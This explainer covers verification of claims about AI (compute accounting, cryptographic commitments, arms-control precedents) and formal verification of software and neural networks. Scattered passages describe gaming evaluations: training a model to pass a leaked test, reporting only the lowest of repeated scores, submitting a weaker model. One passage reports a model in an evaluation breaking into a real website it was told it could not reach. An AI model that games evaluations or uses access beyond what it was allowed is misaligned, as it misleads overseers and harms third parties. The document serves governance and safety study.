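# Verification mechanisms for AI: how claims about systems, data centres and computing power can be checked, and how this differs from formal verification

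## What it means to verify a claim about AI

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), verification means establishing whether a claim about an AI system, its development or its hardware is true, using evidence that a sceptical party can accept. For example, a company may claim that it tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or a government may claim that a data centre on its territory serves only civilian customers. Outsiders usually cannot check such claims directly, and those making them often have a financial or national security interest in the answer.

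Computer scientists use "verification" more narrowly. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, circuit or model satisfies a written specification. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two senses by how certain the result is. A formal proof establishes a technical claim outright, given its assumptions, whereas evidence only makes most claims about AI development more or less likely. Formal verification can still help in checking these claims, for instance when engineers formally verify the software that carries out a check. But most disputes in AI governance are about what somebody did, and a proof about code does not show whether a company ran that code.

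### Provers, verifiers and evidence

The prover is the party that makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the verifier is the party that checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, borrows both terms from computer security. In the paper, the prover may be a private company or a state, which would then have to make its own companies comply. The verifier may be a government body or a third party. Under a treaty between two rival states, each would prove its own compliance and check the other's.

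A rule sets out what the prover must or must not do. A claim is the prover's statement of fact, usually that it followed the rule. Brundage and colleagues count a claim as verifiable if it is precise enough to be falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. Many claims do not meet this standard. They list, as typical statements by AI developers, a promise to follow specified protocols for using data and a promise to act in line with society's interests. An auditor with access to the records could detect a breach of the data protocols, but it is hard to think of any single observation that would refute the promise about society's interests.

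Brundage and colleagues draw on a method from aviation, nuclear power and defence, in which engineers set out a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. The argument needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. For example, a trustworthy power meter on a data centre measures only electricity use. To conclude from its readings that no training took place there, a verifier also needs a sound argument about how much power training draws and how other jobs differ from it.

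Verification is harder because both the prover and the verifier have secrets to protect. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, so the verifier has reason to keep it secret. A prover who sees the test in advance can also train the model to pass it while defeating its purpose. The prover wants to protect its models, data and code from theft. Much of the technical work on AI verification aims to let a verifier learn one agreed fact and nothing else.

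Verification ends with a finding. Baker and colleagues treat enforcement, meaning what happens to a prover that has broken a rule, as a separate step, although some of the same hardware could be used for both.

### Chips, training runs and fingerprints

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Operators install them by the thousand in data centres, which supply power and cooling, and wire them together so that many can share a single job. Baker and colleagues distinguish the data centre, which is the facility, from the cluster, which is the computing equipment inside it. A verifier who has located a data centre still has to establish what the cluster is doing.

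A workload is a job that runs on the chips. Training is the workload that produces a model. Software passes large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, such as answers to users. Both consist largely of the same kind of arithmetic on the same chips, so a verifier who knows only that a cluster is busy cannot tell which workload it is running.

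Compute is computing power used for AI, counted in chips, chip-hours or FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, which depends on how many chips worked, for how long and how fast. The total can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training text. For ordinary language models, a common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text, so training a model with one trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 FLOP. A verifier with access to the figures for both the chips and the model can check one estimate against the other.

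Nearly every proposal uses a cryptographic tool called a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes data at a point in time without revealing it. The prover makes it with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one character gives a string with no visible relation to the old one, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string.

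Suppose a company finishes a training run in March, computes the fingerprint of its training log and gives the verifier only the fingerprint. In September the verifier picks that log for inspection, and the company discloses it, either directly or inside a machine that both sides trust. The verifier hashes the disclosed file, and if the result matches the fingerprint, the company has not altered the log since March. If the log's contents are easy to guess, the verifier could work them out before disclosure. For example, if a log could contain only the word "training" or the word "inference", the verifier could hash both words and see which result matches the fingerprint. To prevent this, the company adds a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint and reveals the string when it discloses the log.

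A company can invent a log and then commit to it, so a commitment doesn't make the data true. But the company can no longer adjust its story after hearing the verifier's questions, which makes a false log easier to test against other evidence.

### What AI governance took from arms control

The governance sense of verification comes largely from arms control, where rival states must judge each other's conduct without a higher authority to compel compliance. In 1988 the UN Disarmament Commission adopted sixteen principles of verification, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reprinted in *Verification in all its aspects, including the role of the United Nations* (2008). Principle 11 requires arrangements that can provide timely, "clear and convincing evidence of compliance or non-compliance". Principle 16 requires a regime to cover all relevant weapons, facilities, locations, installations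 and activities. Inspectors could gather excellent evidence at every site they visit and still fail the second requirement by missing a site nobody told them about. Under other principles, verifiers may request inspections only to determine compliance and should avoid undue interference in a state's internal affairs.

The same volume contains the 2007 report of a panel of government experts, who described verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. They wanted it to detect violations early enough for other states to respond, deter would-be violators, and build confidence among those who comply. They also acknowledged that with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, inspectors may miss a violation, or may find an activity but be unable to confirm that it is illicit. The second problem applies almost unchanged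 to AI chips, because owning and running them is usually legal and the rule concerns what they run.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, supplies the distinction on which much of AI verification rests. As the IAEA (2022) explains in its *Safeguards Glossary*, the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful nuclear activities. States declare their material, and the agency checks the declarations in two respects:

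- **Correctness:** whether what the state declared is true, so that none of the declared material has gone to a prohibited purpose.
- **Completeness:** whether the state declared everything it had to declare, so that no undeclared material or activity exists.

Since the early 1990s, law and practice have allowed the agency to look for things a state never declared. Lawyers have argued over this at length, and a few states have since challenged it.

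According to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state has remained in peaceful activities if the state faithfully implements both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol to it. The agency bases this conclusion on finding no indication that the state diverted declared material, misused its facilities or kept anything undeclared. As of the end of 2022, it had drawn this conclusion for 74 countries. Even after decades of practice, then, the agency concludes that a state has declared everything because a thorough search found no sign otherwise.

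### How the idea reached AI

Brundage and colleagues applied this way of thinking to AI policy, starting from a domestic worry. Developers had published ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether they followed them. Brundage and colleagues observe that people who board an aeroplane trust the technologies, laws and institutions behind airline safety and largely ignore the manufacturer's publicity. AI had nothing comparable. They also feared a race in which developers cut corners because they cannot tell whether their competitors are doing so. A workshop in April 2019 led to a report with ten recommendations, covering institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as records of how a system was developed) and hardware (such as security features in AI chips and precise measurement of compute).

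An appendix to that report discusses arms control and makes a point that later writers have built on. Brundage and colleagues note that code, data and models cost almost nothing to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that somebody had to manufacture, that inspectors can count, and that can do only a finite, known number of operations a second. They call the idea of hardware-based verification exploratory and do not claim to know what it would look like.

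By 2025 that remark had moved to the centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists whose views are not necessarily the UN's, is concerned with the most capable general-purpose models and with tension between major powers. The Board defines verification as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party", and adds that this must happen without exposing the AI system or proprietary information. (The Board uses "attest" loosely here. In computing, attestation has a narrower meaning: a report, signed with a key held in hardware, that states what device or code is running.)

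The Board argues that compute is worth monitoring because frontier models cannot do without it, and the amount used to train them has doubled about every six months for a decade. The Board also notes that large clusters are easy to notice, their capacity is measurable, and suppliers can withhold chips, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Few companies are involved, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board considers some properties verifiable "today or in the near future", including the amount and location of compute and the provenance of training data. That phrase covers properties that vary widely in how hard they are to verify. For built-in hardware checks that would hold up between rival states, the Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

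Engineering standards distinguish verification, which confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the needs of its intended use. A bridge built exactly to a drawing that assumed too light a load would pass verification but fail validation. Rules on AI can fail in the same way. Baker and colleagues stress that a verifier might confirm beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, yet the model could still have the harmful capabilities that the rule was supposed to prevent. Checking whether the rule serves its purpose requires a separate analysis.

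Certification is a statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Brundage and colleagues explain that in some safety-critical industries, a regulator grants a certificate only after accepting a documented case containing evidence and argument. The public sees the certificate but rarely sees the case, so its confidence depends on the competence and independence of the body that issued the certificate.

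### What each kind of claim requires

People who talk about "verifying AI" may mean different claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three that might matter to a US–China agreement: that certain chips run only inference, that the model in service is the one that passed agreed tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification hardware and has a commercial interest in demand for it, but its examples are useful because each requires different evidence. The table lists these and other common claims.

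| Claim | Example | What would have to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | "We have 30,000 AI chips, all at two named sites." | Every listed chip exists, stands where the list puts it and appears only once; the prover controls no others. |
| Compute used | "This training run took 6 × 10^25 FLOP." | The number of chips, their working time and their speed yield that total, and the size of the model and its data agree with it. |
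| Type of workload | "This cluster does only inference." | The cluster's activity over the whole period fits inference and leaves no room for training. |
| Identity of the served model | "Users get the model that passed the agreed tests." | The weights producing the answers are the tested weights, including at moments the prover could not predict. |
| Training data | "We trained on this data set, which contains no prohibited biological sequences." | This data set produced these weights, nothing else went in, and the set lacks the prohibited material. |
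| An agreed property of the model | "The model scores below the agreed limit on a test of help with weapons." | The result is genuine, it belongs to the right model, and the test measures what the rule is about. |
| Absence of a prohibited activity | "We ran no training above 10^26 FLOP this year." | Every large use of every chip available to the prover, all year, was something else. |

Some of these claims depend on others. The result of an evaluation, which tests a model to measure what it can do or how it behaves, is of little use to the public if the company serves a different model from the one it submitted. A verifier can observe a test score from outside the model, but claims about what goes on inside it are much harder to verify. The Board regards current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier models as inadequate for verifying such claims to another party.

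A small change in the wording of a rule about training data can make compliance harder to verify. Baker and colleagues consider a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's data to be within reach of the methods they study, but do not claim the same for a rule covering all of it. Breaking the stricter rule might take only a little data, and therefore little compute, which methods that rely on sampling and estimates could mistake for noise.

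The hardest claim in the table to verify is that something did not happen, because no single piece of evidence can establish it. A prover can show that a training run took place by producing its log, weights and data, but showing that no such run took place means accounting for every place and time in which one could have happened. Testing the company's public products is not enough, since a model trained in secret might never appear among them. Several other rows also include claims of absence ("controls no others", "nothing else went in"), and these tend to be the difficult parts to verify.

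Inspectors can check that a prohibited activity has not taken place by choosing a resource it requires and accounting for all of that resource. Nuclear inspectors do this with uranium and plutonium. For AI, Baker and colleagues choose compute, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track. If every large block of chip time went to something permitted, no large prohibited run took place. They acknowledge that this method reveals little about small-scale activity, and that as chips and algorithms improve, a given capability needs less compute and falls below whatever threshold the rule sets.

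### A worked example

Take a company that makes the last claim in the table: "We ran no training above 10^26 FLOP this year." Assume that each of its chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second while training. (The maximum speed in a manufacturer's specification would be higher, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.) A run that just reaches the limit then needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

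That is 96 days of work on 30,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000. About 7,900 chips could just finish it by running day and night for the whole year, so an organisation with well below that number could not have broken the rule with chips of this speed. Chips twice as fast would halve all these figures.

The verifier needs to settle exactly what the claim means before anyone gathers evidence. If the company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, stops, and later continues from the same weights with another 6 × 10^25, has it done one run above the limit or two below it? Does a run that began last November count? Does "we" include a subsidiary, or a supplier that trained the model under contract? If the verifier leaves these questions open, the company may have defeated the purpose of the rule even though its claim is true.

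Once its terms are defined, the claim has two parts. The first, correctness, concerns the runs that the company declared. Suppose it declared five, the largest at 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier has to establish that each run was what the company says it was and used the stated compute, because the largest might really have used twice as much. The evidence can be tied to a named run with a log, a data set and a resulting model, all of which the company could have fixed by commitment at the time.

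The completeness part of the claim concerns everything the company did not list. According to Baker and colleagues, the company could hide a violation by using its declared chips for an undeclared run, or by using chips that the verifier does not know about, whether in a hidden data centre or scattered over many sites. The Board notes that a developer can also rent capacity in another jurisdiction, which adds to the problem.

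The more chips a company has, the larger the share of their hours a verifier must account for. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a run at the limit would use 8% of them. If the verifier can explain 90% of the hours, the remaining 88 million are enough to contain the forbidden run, whereas explaining 95% leaves 44 million, which is too few. For a company with a million chips, the same run would use only 0.8% of the total, so it could fit within the unexplained hours even if the verifier explained 99%.

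The verifier also cannot treat the two hiding places separately. The 44 million unexplained chip-hours are too few for a full run, as are the 26 million the company would get from secretly renting 3,000 chips for a year, but together they come to 70 million, which is enough. Splitting one run across both would be awkward to engineer, but a cautious verifier would not rely on that. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as holding each part of the check to half the overall limit. For the company with 100,000 chips, that would mean tolerating no more than about 35 million unexplained chip-hours, or 4% of its yearly total.

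## Mathematical proof about programs and neural networks

Formal verification leaves no margin like the unexplained chip-hours that the verifier in the worked example had to tolerate. A sound proof establishes that a property holds in every case the specification covers, including cases no tester would think to try. But the proof is about a mathematical description of a program, circuit or model, so it applies to the real thing only as far as that description is accurate.

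### Model checking: searching every state

Model checking is an exhaustive search. An engineer describes a system as a set of states, each a complete snapshot of its variables, and a set of transitions, the steps from one state to another. The engineer then writes the required property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually, or until something else happens. A program called a model checker visits every state the system can reach. If it finds a violation, it prints the path that led there, which is called a counterexample.

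Suppose a regulator wants AI chips that work only under a licence. The chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, keeps three yes-or-no variables: *licensed* (a valid licence is present), *running* (a job is in progress) and *suspended* (a half-finished job is waiting in memory). All three start at "no", and five events can change them:

- **Install:** *licensed* becomes yes.
- **Start:** *running* becomes yes, but only if the chip has a licence and no other job is running or suspended.
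- **Suspend:** a running job pauses, so *running* becomes no and *suspended* becomes yes.
- **Resume:** a suspended job continues, so *running* becomes yes and *suspended* becomes no.
- **Expire:** *licensed* becomes no, and the firmware stops any running job.

The property is "never running while unlicensed", or in temporal logic

G ¬(running ∧ ¬licensed),

where G means "in every state from now on", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Three variables give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Working outwards from the starting state, the checker finds a violation after five steps: install, start, suspend, expire, resume. Expiry stops running jobs, but this job was suspended at the time, and the resume event never checks the licence. If the engineer makes resume require a licence and repeats the search, the checker reaches five of the eight states and finds no violation in any of them. For this model,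 that is a proof.

Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so n variables give 2^n. Twenty variables give about a million states, which a laptop can search easily. But a 64-bit clock for the expiry date adds 64 variables, which multiplies the number of states by 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion states a second, searching that many would take almost 600 years. Engineers get round this by handling large sets of states together and by simplifying the model. The firmware model above, for example, has no clock and lets the licence expire at any moment, so it covers every behaviour possible with a real clock and some that are not.

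A chip that never starts any job also satisfies the property, so a buyer who wants a usable chip needs a second property, for instance that a chip with a lasting licence eventually finishes its waiting job. The search covers every sequence of the five listed events but no other events, so it misses an attacker who disturbs the chip's supply voltage to make it skip the licence check.

### Theorem proving

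Theorem proving replaces the search with an argument about all states at once. In the repaired firmware, the chip is not running at the start, so the property holds. Suppose it holds just before some event. Install gives the chip a licence, start and resume both require one, and suspend and expire leave the chip not running, so the property still holds after the event. By induction, it holds after any sequence of events. These five checks would suffice even if the firmware had a thousand more variables, provided that no other event changed *licensed* or *running*.

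For real programs such arguments can run to millions of lines, so people write them in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Lean is the proof assistant in most of the recent news. As *AIProver* (2026) explains, Lean represents a theorem as a type and a proof as a term of that type, and a small trusted kernel checks that the two match. The kernel could contain an error, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a recent bug of this kind. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another.

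This arrangement lets a sceptical verifier check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof, which he found with the company's AI model, Claude, consisted of roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. That was too much for anyone to read, but the non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and the next day declared "full confidence" in the proof.

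Somebody still has to read the theorem. *AIProver* points out that Lean can certify that a proof is valid and has no gaps, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a two-line attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem which asserts that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement all the same, although it would reject any attempted proof. It is easier to be misled by a true statement that falls short of the intended one. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code by Xena's count. In around 38 of those, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

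The best-known formally verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009 its developers finished proving, with the proof assistant Isabelle, that nearly 9,000 lines of C code behave exactly as specified. This proof took about twenty person-years. The developers later extended it to the compiled machine code and proved that the kernel keeps programs from interfering with one another. The proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes, so a hardware fault could break this isolation even though the proofs are valid.

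### Proofs written by AI systems

Few organisations followed this example because proving 9,000 lines of code correct took twenty person-years. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on AI-written proofs, notes that provably correct kernels, compilers and cryptographic software are in use, but that verification remains rare in production systems.

The cost fell sharply in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

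Google DeepMind followed in November with Signal, the protocol that encrypts messages in several widely used apps. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that AI agents had verified its core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. The agents began by defining in Lean what each processor instruction does and how memory, system calls and Linux processes behave, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. They then wrote about 1.2 million lines of reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million more to connect it to the compiled program. (DeepMind's own announcement counts "over three million" lines of proof.)

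The work took four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that AI models helped turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, but that human experts reviewed every one. As a test, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both faulty versions insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications were strong enough to rule out those two bugs, but it does not prove that Signal as a whole is secure. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole software library.

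When proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty shifts to the specification and the model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this argument in *The proof is in the spec* on behalf of a company that sells verification services, but people with other interests agree. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run a verification company, warn that developers who let AI write the specifications may feel safer than they are. The same article quotes the head of a software-testing company who spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects by testing the verified code.

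A theorem can also be valid but not apply to the code that the computer runs. This can happen when an AI agent writing the proof paraphrases a research paper instead of transcribing the code. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which includes instructions for AI agents that write Lean proofs about code, requires every object in the Lean file to correspond to a named part of the program. Starting from the compiled program, as DeepMind did, removes much of the risk of a mismatch, though the definitions of the processor and operating system still have to be correct.

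### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a program, but nobody wrote its logic down, and engineers cannot look through its weights for a line that checks a licence. They can still state some properties of its outputs. The most studied is local robustness. For an input x and a small distance ε,

for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

In other words, every input within distance ε of x gets the same predicted class as x. For images, researchers usually measure distance as the largest change to any one colour value, so ε = 1/255 lets each value move one step of brightness up or down. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^3072 variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits, so testing can cover only a negligible share of them.

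Most of the networks that researchers have verified use units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore in one of two modes, and once all the modes are fixed, the network is a linear function. But n units have up to 2^n combinations of modes, the same doubling that limits model checking. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that splits a unit into its two cases only when the proof needs it. They applied it to 45 experimental networks, each with 300 units, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. The checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

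Current tools calculate limits on what each unit can produce, and split the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and output y = a + b. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so adding their limits shows only that y is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim. The tool then splits on the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and y is again at most 1. So y stays below 1.5 for every x in the range, including values that were never tested.

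Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers) to 138 million. Some of the tasks were:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around the variants of a sentence gets the same class |
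| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn the network advises |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The class stays the same when colour values change by up to 1/255 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | Local robustness |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same under changes to anything from one pixel value to all 150,528 |

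The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, finished a close second. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which once took days, now have a time limit of under two minutes each.

These results provide little evidence about the largest AI systems. The trillion-weight model in the earlier compute example is about 7,000 times larger than VGG-16. Today's language models are transformers, and the two small vision transformers in the table had two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters. Networks that are easy to verify may also perform poorly. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained specifically so that tools could prove them robust. At ε = 8/255, one of them classified 57% of test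 images correctly and was provably robust on only 35%. Even for networks of this kind, the winning tool failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

The tools also produce wrong results. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, yet one tool in the top four gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. If a tool wrongly reports a proof and no competitor finds a counterexample, the error may go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate checker can examine, as Lean's kernel does. Rounding is another source of error, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. An input very close to a boundary can therefore change class depending on the software that runs the network.

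### Why nobody can prove that a model is "honest"

A computer can evaluate both parts of the robustness property: the distance between two images and the predicted class. There is no comparable formal definition of "the model is honest". Writing one would require a formal account of what each sentence asserts, whether it is true, and whether the model has information to the contrary. Distance is also hard to define for text, because adding the word "not" changes only a few characters but can reverse the meaning.

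The sentence classifier in the competition comes closest to this problem. One version recognises when people ask a chatbot whether it is a robot. Researchers generated variants of each question, used a separate language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. A tool can prove that the classifier recognises everything in the box as the same kind of question. The proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, the language model that produced the numbers, or the chatbot's answer.

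Researchers can choose a narrower definition and prove results about it. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. They prove that, under their strict definitions, safety and trust are incompatible with always matching or exceeding human capability. Their definition of safety is exact, but it differs from what most people mean by safety or trust. An honest speaker can be mistaken, and a system can give accurate instructions for making a nerve agent without making a false claim.

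### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees to powerful AI systems regardless. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests can find dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out. They recall that ChatGPT underwent months of evaluation, and that users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Their proposal has three components:

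- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a procedure that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be an outright proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. For a power grid, for example, the specification might forbid any line from exceeding its rated load, and the verifier would block an AI system's instruction unless it could show that every line would stay within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise in general, and suggest defining harm for each setting or using several specifications at once.

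The main objection is that the guarantee applies to a model of the world rather than the world itself. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification deduces results from fully specified rules, which are rarely available in physics, chemistry and biology. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees about its onboard software but no proof that it would land. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that the proposal took the problem and "just moved it around a bit", since its supporters must now convince others that the world model is accurate. He would rather they spent the time studying specific threats directly.

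A co-author of the proposal answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, conceding that every guarantee is relative to a model but arguing that a model can be true without being exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. If it is right, a proof that holds for every temperature below 50 also holds for the actual one. The firmware model took the same approach by allowing the licence to expire at any moment. Engineers could also add a monitor that compares the real system with the model and switches control to a simpler backup when they diverge. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system a few steps ahead, which is easier than proving the system safe indefinitely.

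The reply is convincing if someone can establish that the model leaves out nothing relevant. That is easy for the licence, which at any moment has either expired or not. Another proposal in the reply is to prove that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells. That proof would need a complete list of those proteins and a model that never misses a harmful interaction, and only laboratory evidence could support either. A monitor would help in many engineering settings, but less where the first deviation would already be disastrous.

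The two sides are closer on scope than their titles suggest. The reply describes the approach as unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. It also predicted that AI would make formal proofs much easier to produce, and work from 2026 supports this for software. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected modelling and specification to remain the harder part, as they still are for physical systems. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that tools can analyse formally, but this is mostly a research programme so far.

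### From a proved program to a verified claim

Dickson also asked how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. For AI governance, this matters more than whether the proof is valid. If a chipmaker proves the repaired licensing firmware correct and an independent body checks the proof, a data centre operator could still load different firmware, which the proof doesn't cover, onto its chips. The reply to the critics proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular machine, and attestation is one way to do this.

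The reply goes further and gives an example of what could be guaranteed: that a cluster used no more than an agreed amount of compute in training. A proof could show that a metering program counts operations correctly, but the verifier would need separate evidence that this program ran on every chip in the cluster throughout the period, and that nobody trained the model partly on other chips.

| | Formal verification | Verification of a claim about AI |
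|---|---|---|
| Object | An artefact: a program, circuit or network, as a mathematical model describes it | A party's conduct: what a company or state trained, ran, served or declared |
| Adversary | Any input or sequence of events that the model allows | A prover who may lie, swap software, tamper with instruments or hide chips |
| Kind of certainty | Deductive: the property holds in every modelled case, given the assumptions | A degree of confidence, which new evidence can raise or lower |
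| Dependence on a specification | Total: without a formal property there is nothing to prove | The claim must be precise enough to refute, but can be in ordinary language |
| What remains unproved | That the specification captures the intention, that the model matches the machine, that this program is the one running, and that nothing else ran | That no violation escaped the evidence, and that the rule serves its purpose |

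## Testing a model and designing it to be safe

Nobody can prove that a large language model is honest or harmless, so developers rely on evaluations, which might test whether the model can find a security flaw or whether it refuses dangerous requests. Developers also design safeguards into models and the chips that run them. A developer can do either of these well in private without giving anyone else a reason to believe the result, although people often describe both as verification.

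### A sound test and an unverified claim

A law might ban the release of any model that answers more than 15 of 100 questions correctly on an agreed test of weapons knowledge. If a company announces that its model answered 14 correctly, the announcement does not establish which model the company tested, however good the test is. The company might have tested an early version, a version with safeguards that it later removed, or a different, smaller model.

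Nor does the announcement establish how often the company ran the test. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary. A model that answers each question correctly with a probability of 20% scores 20 on average, but it has about a 13% chance of scoring 15 or less on any one run. If the company runs the test ten times and publishes only the lowest score, its chance of appearing to comply is

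1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75,

assuming that the questions and runs are independent. The published score would be genuine, and the model would still be over the limit on average.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss how one country could rely on an evaluation of another's model. They want assurance that the test was effective, but also that the evaluators tested the right model and that the process kept both sides' secrets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would probably kill everyone, published their work and later wrote an informal account of it. MIRI's *Summary* suggests checking that the weights under test match the weights in use, which could expose a developer who had submitted a weaker model. Cryptographic proofs or signed hardware reports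 could confirm the match, and evaluators working inside the company could look for results it had left out.

Everyone involved in a test can also be wrong about its conditions. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems, according to an opinion column in SC Media. In an evaluation that the testing company Irregular ran for OpenAI, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real site.

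The column recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test software, the actual network access, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. An evaluator who discovers a fault months later could work out which results it affected. A regulator could use the same record to compare the safeguards in the test with those in the released product. Because the evaluator writes the record, a sceptic would want the evaluator to commit to it at the time of the run, so that any later rewriting could be detected.

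### A verified score on a poor test

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well models write software. It consists of 500 real faults in open-source programs. The model receives a description of each fault and tries to repair it, and automated tests that it cannot see check the repair. "Verified" means only that software engineers screened the problems. OpenAI had three of them review each candidate in 2024.

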